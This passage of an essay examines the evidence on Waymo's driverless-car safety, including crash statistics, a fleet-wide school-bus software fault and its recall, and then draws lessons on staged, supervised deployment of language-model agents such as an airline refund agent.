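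Another criticism is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA considers that bar far too low. Teoh and colleagues call the average a legitimate baseline but say a car that beats it isn't necessarily "safe". Waymo's page cites a stricter comparison, from a study the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years, though that group still includes drunk drivers.

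Some of the benefit also comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments don't depend on passengers and fell by about as much as injuries.

Waymo's record is still short for judging fatal crashes, which are rare. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, but at the human rate in their data the cars would have been in only about one fatal crash, and would have had a one in three chance of being in none. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human one. The RAND calculation gave 275 million because it used a lower, national rate. Waymo has now driven more than 136 million miles, but not without a death. *Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's Phoenix figures,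 describes a motorcyclist who hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to test whether its rate of fatal crashes differs from that of human drivers.

Records for new cities are short as well. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

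The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says splitting them would leave too little data for each. If its cars drive two million miles a week, a version in use for a month covers about eight million miles. Human drivers would have fewer than two serious-injury crashes over that distance. A faulty new version could therefore do a lot of harm before the crash rate showed it.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

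One faulty version of Waymo's driving software reached the road in the autumn of 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop sign. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the bus was still loading. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week by then, NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other incidents besides the one it knew about.

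Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and as a result a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and move off. The fault affected all 3,067 cars running the software. Waymo released the new version widely in mid-September, saw the first known incident on 22 September, and installed a fix in steps between 5 and 17 November. The fleet probably drove about 14 million miles before the fix began to reach it.

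A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers the children on one route, but shared software gave thousands of Waymo cars the same fault within weeks, although their earlier record around school buses may have been good. The shared software also meant that one repair could reach every car. There were no collisions, so injury figures would not have revealed the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo knew of 12 citations, while its safety chief said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If so, the error rate may have been below one in 1,000, but citations cover only the violations that somebody recorded and pursued.

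Incidents continued after the fix. The Austin school district had counted 23 by late January 2026. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils were travelling. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would do so.

The software wasn't to blame in every incident. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The software had correctly referred a doubtful case to a person who got it wrong, so an evaluator has to count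 the people who handle referrals as part of the system.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the company said the fix was complete. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

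Other failures don't appear in crash statistics. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because they could not handle unlit traffic lights. Human drivers make mistakes at dark junctions too, but they don't all stop at once. A frozen car would appear in the crash record only if somebody hit it, so the record leaves out the delay to everyone stuck behind.

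Waymo has also moved back a stage when it found a problem it couldn't yet repair, keeping its cars on the road but withdrawing them from the conditions where they had failed. On faster roads, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water. During the repair work, the company restricted the weather its cars could drive in and updated their maps, as NHTSA (2026) records. In another recall, the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, and NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix.

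### What carries over to language-model agents

Agents based on language models can go through the same stages, with limits on tools, permissions and money instead of streets and weather. An agent that handles an airline's refunds might first draft decisions that nobody acts on, then propose them to staff, then approve small refunds alone. The airline could try each new version on a few customers before using it for everyone, since every copy will share its faults. If the agent starts misreading one kind of ticket, the airline can stop giving it those tickets and let it keep handling the rest.

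A silent trial provides less evidence about the airline's agent than about a diagnostic assistant. The assistant's diagnosis doesn't change the patient's illness, so an evaluator can score it later. But an agent's second step depends on what its first step did, and a customer who receives a different reply will write back differently. Driving researchers can model how other drivers would have reacted if a car had acted differently, though Salako and Muhammad caution that the results depend on the model used. A customer's replies would be even harder to model, so the first real evidence about an agent may have to come from supervised use.

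*LiSA* (2026) takes a gradual approach to the guardrails that decide what an agent may do. The system draws general rules from reported mistakes and counts how often each rule later proves right or wrong. It reuses a rule only if a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy is high enough, and the operator can set different thresholds for different kinds of decision. For example, if we treat every level of accuracy as equally likely at the start and use the 5th percentile as the lower estimate, a rule that was right three times out of three gets 47 per cent, and one that was right 30 times out of 30 gets 91 per cent. But the counts depend on the feedback that people happen to send, so they have the same selection problem as the doctors' checks.

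Driving is also easier to evaluate than most agents' work. The task changes little from year to year, and a crash is obvious. American law requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, and police records allow comparison with human drivers. Waymo also publishes its mileage, though Teoh and colleagues note that no national rule requires this and that its rivals release little or nothing. When an agent answers legal questions, books travel and edits spreadsheets, its work can't be measured in a single unit like the mile, and a wrong answer may never be noticed. Users can also change what they ask for as soon as they learn what the agent can do.

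A car can usually stop somewhere safe when something goes wrong, although the power cut showed that stopping can also cause problems. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's booking may leave the customer without a seat on either flight. The airline can reduce this risk by letting the agent act alone only on steps that staff can reverse.

Agents also handle cases much faster than evidence about their performance arrives. A refund agent could get through a horizon of 158 cases in a few minutes, while a wrongly refused customer might take a month to complain. The airline would need to cap the number of refunds as well as their size, and keep the cap in place until the time for complaints had passed.
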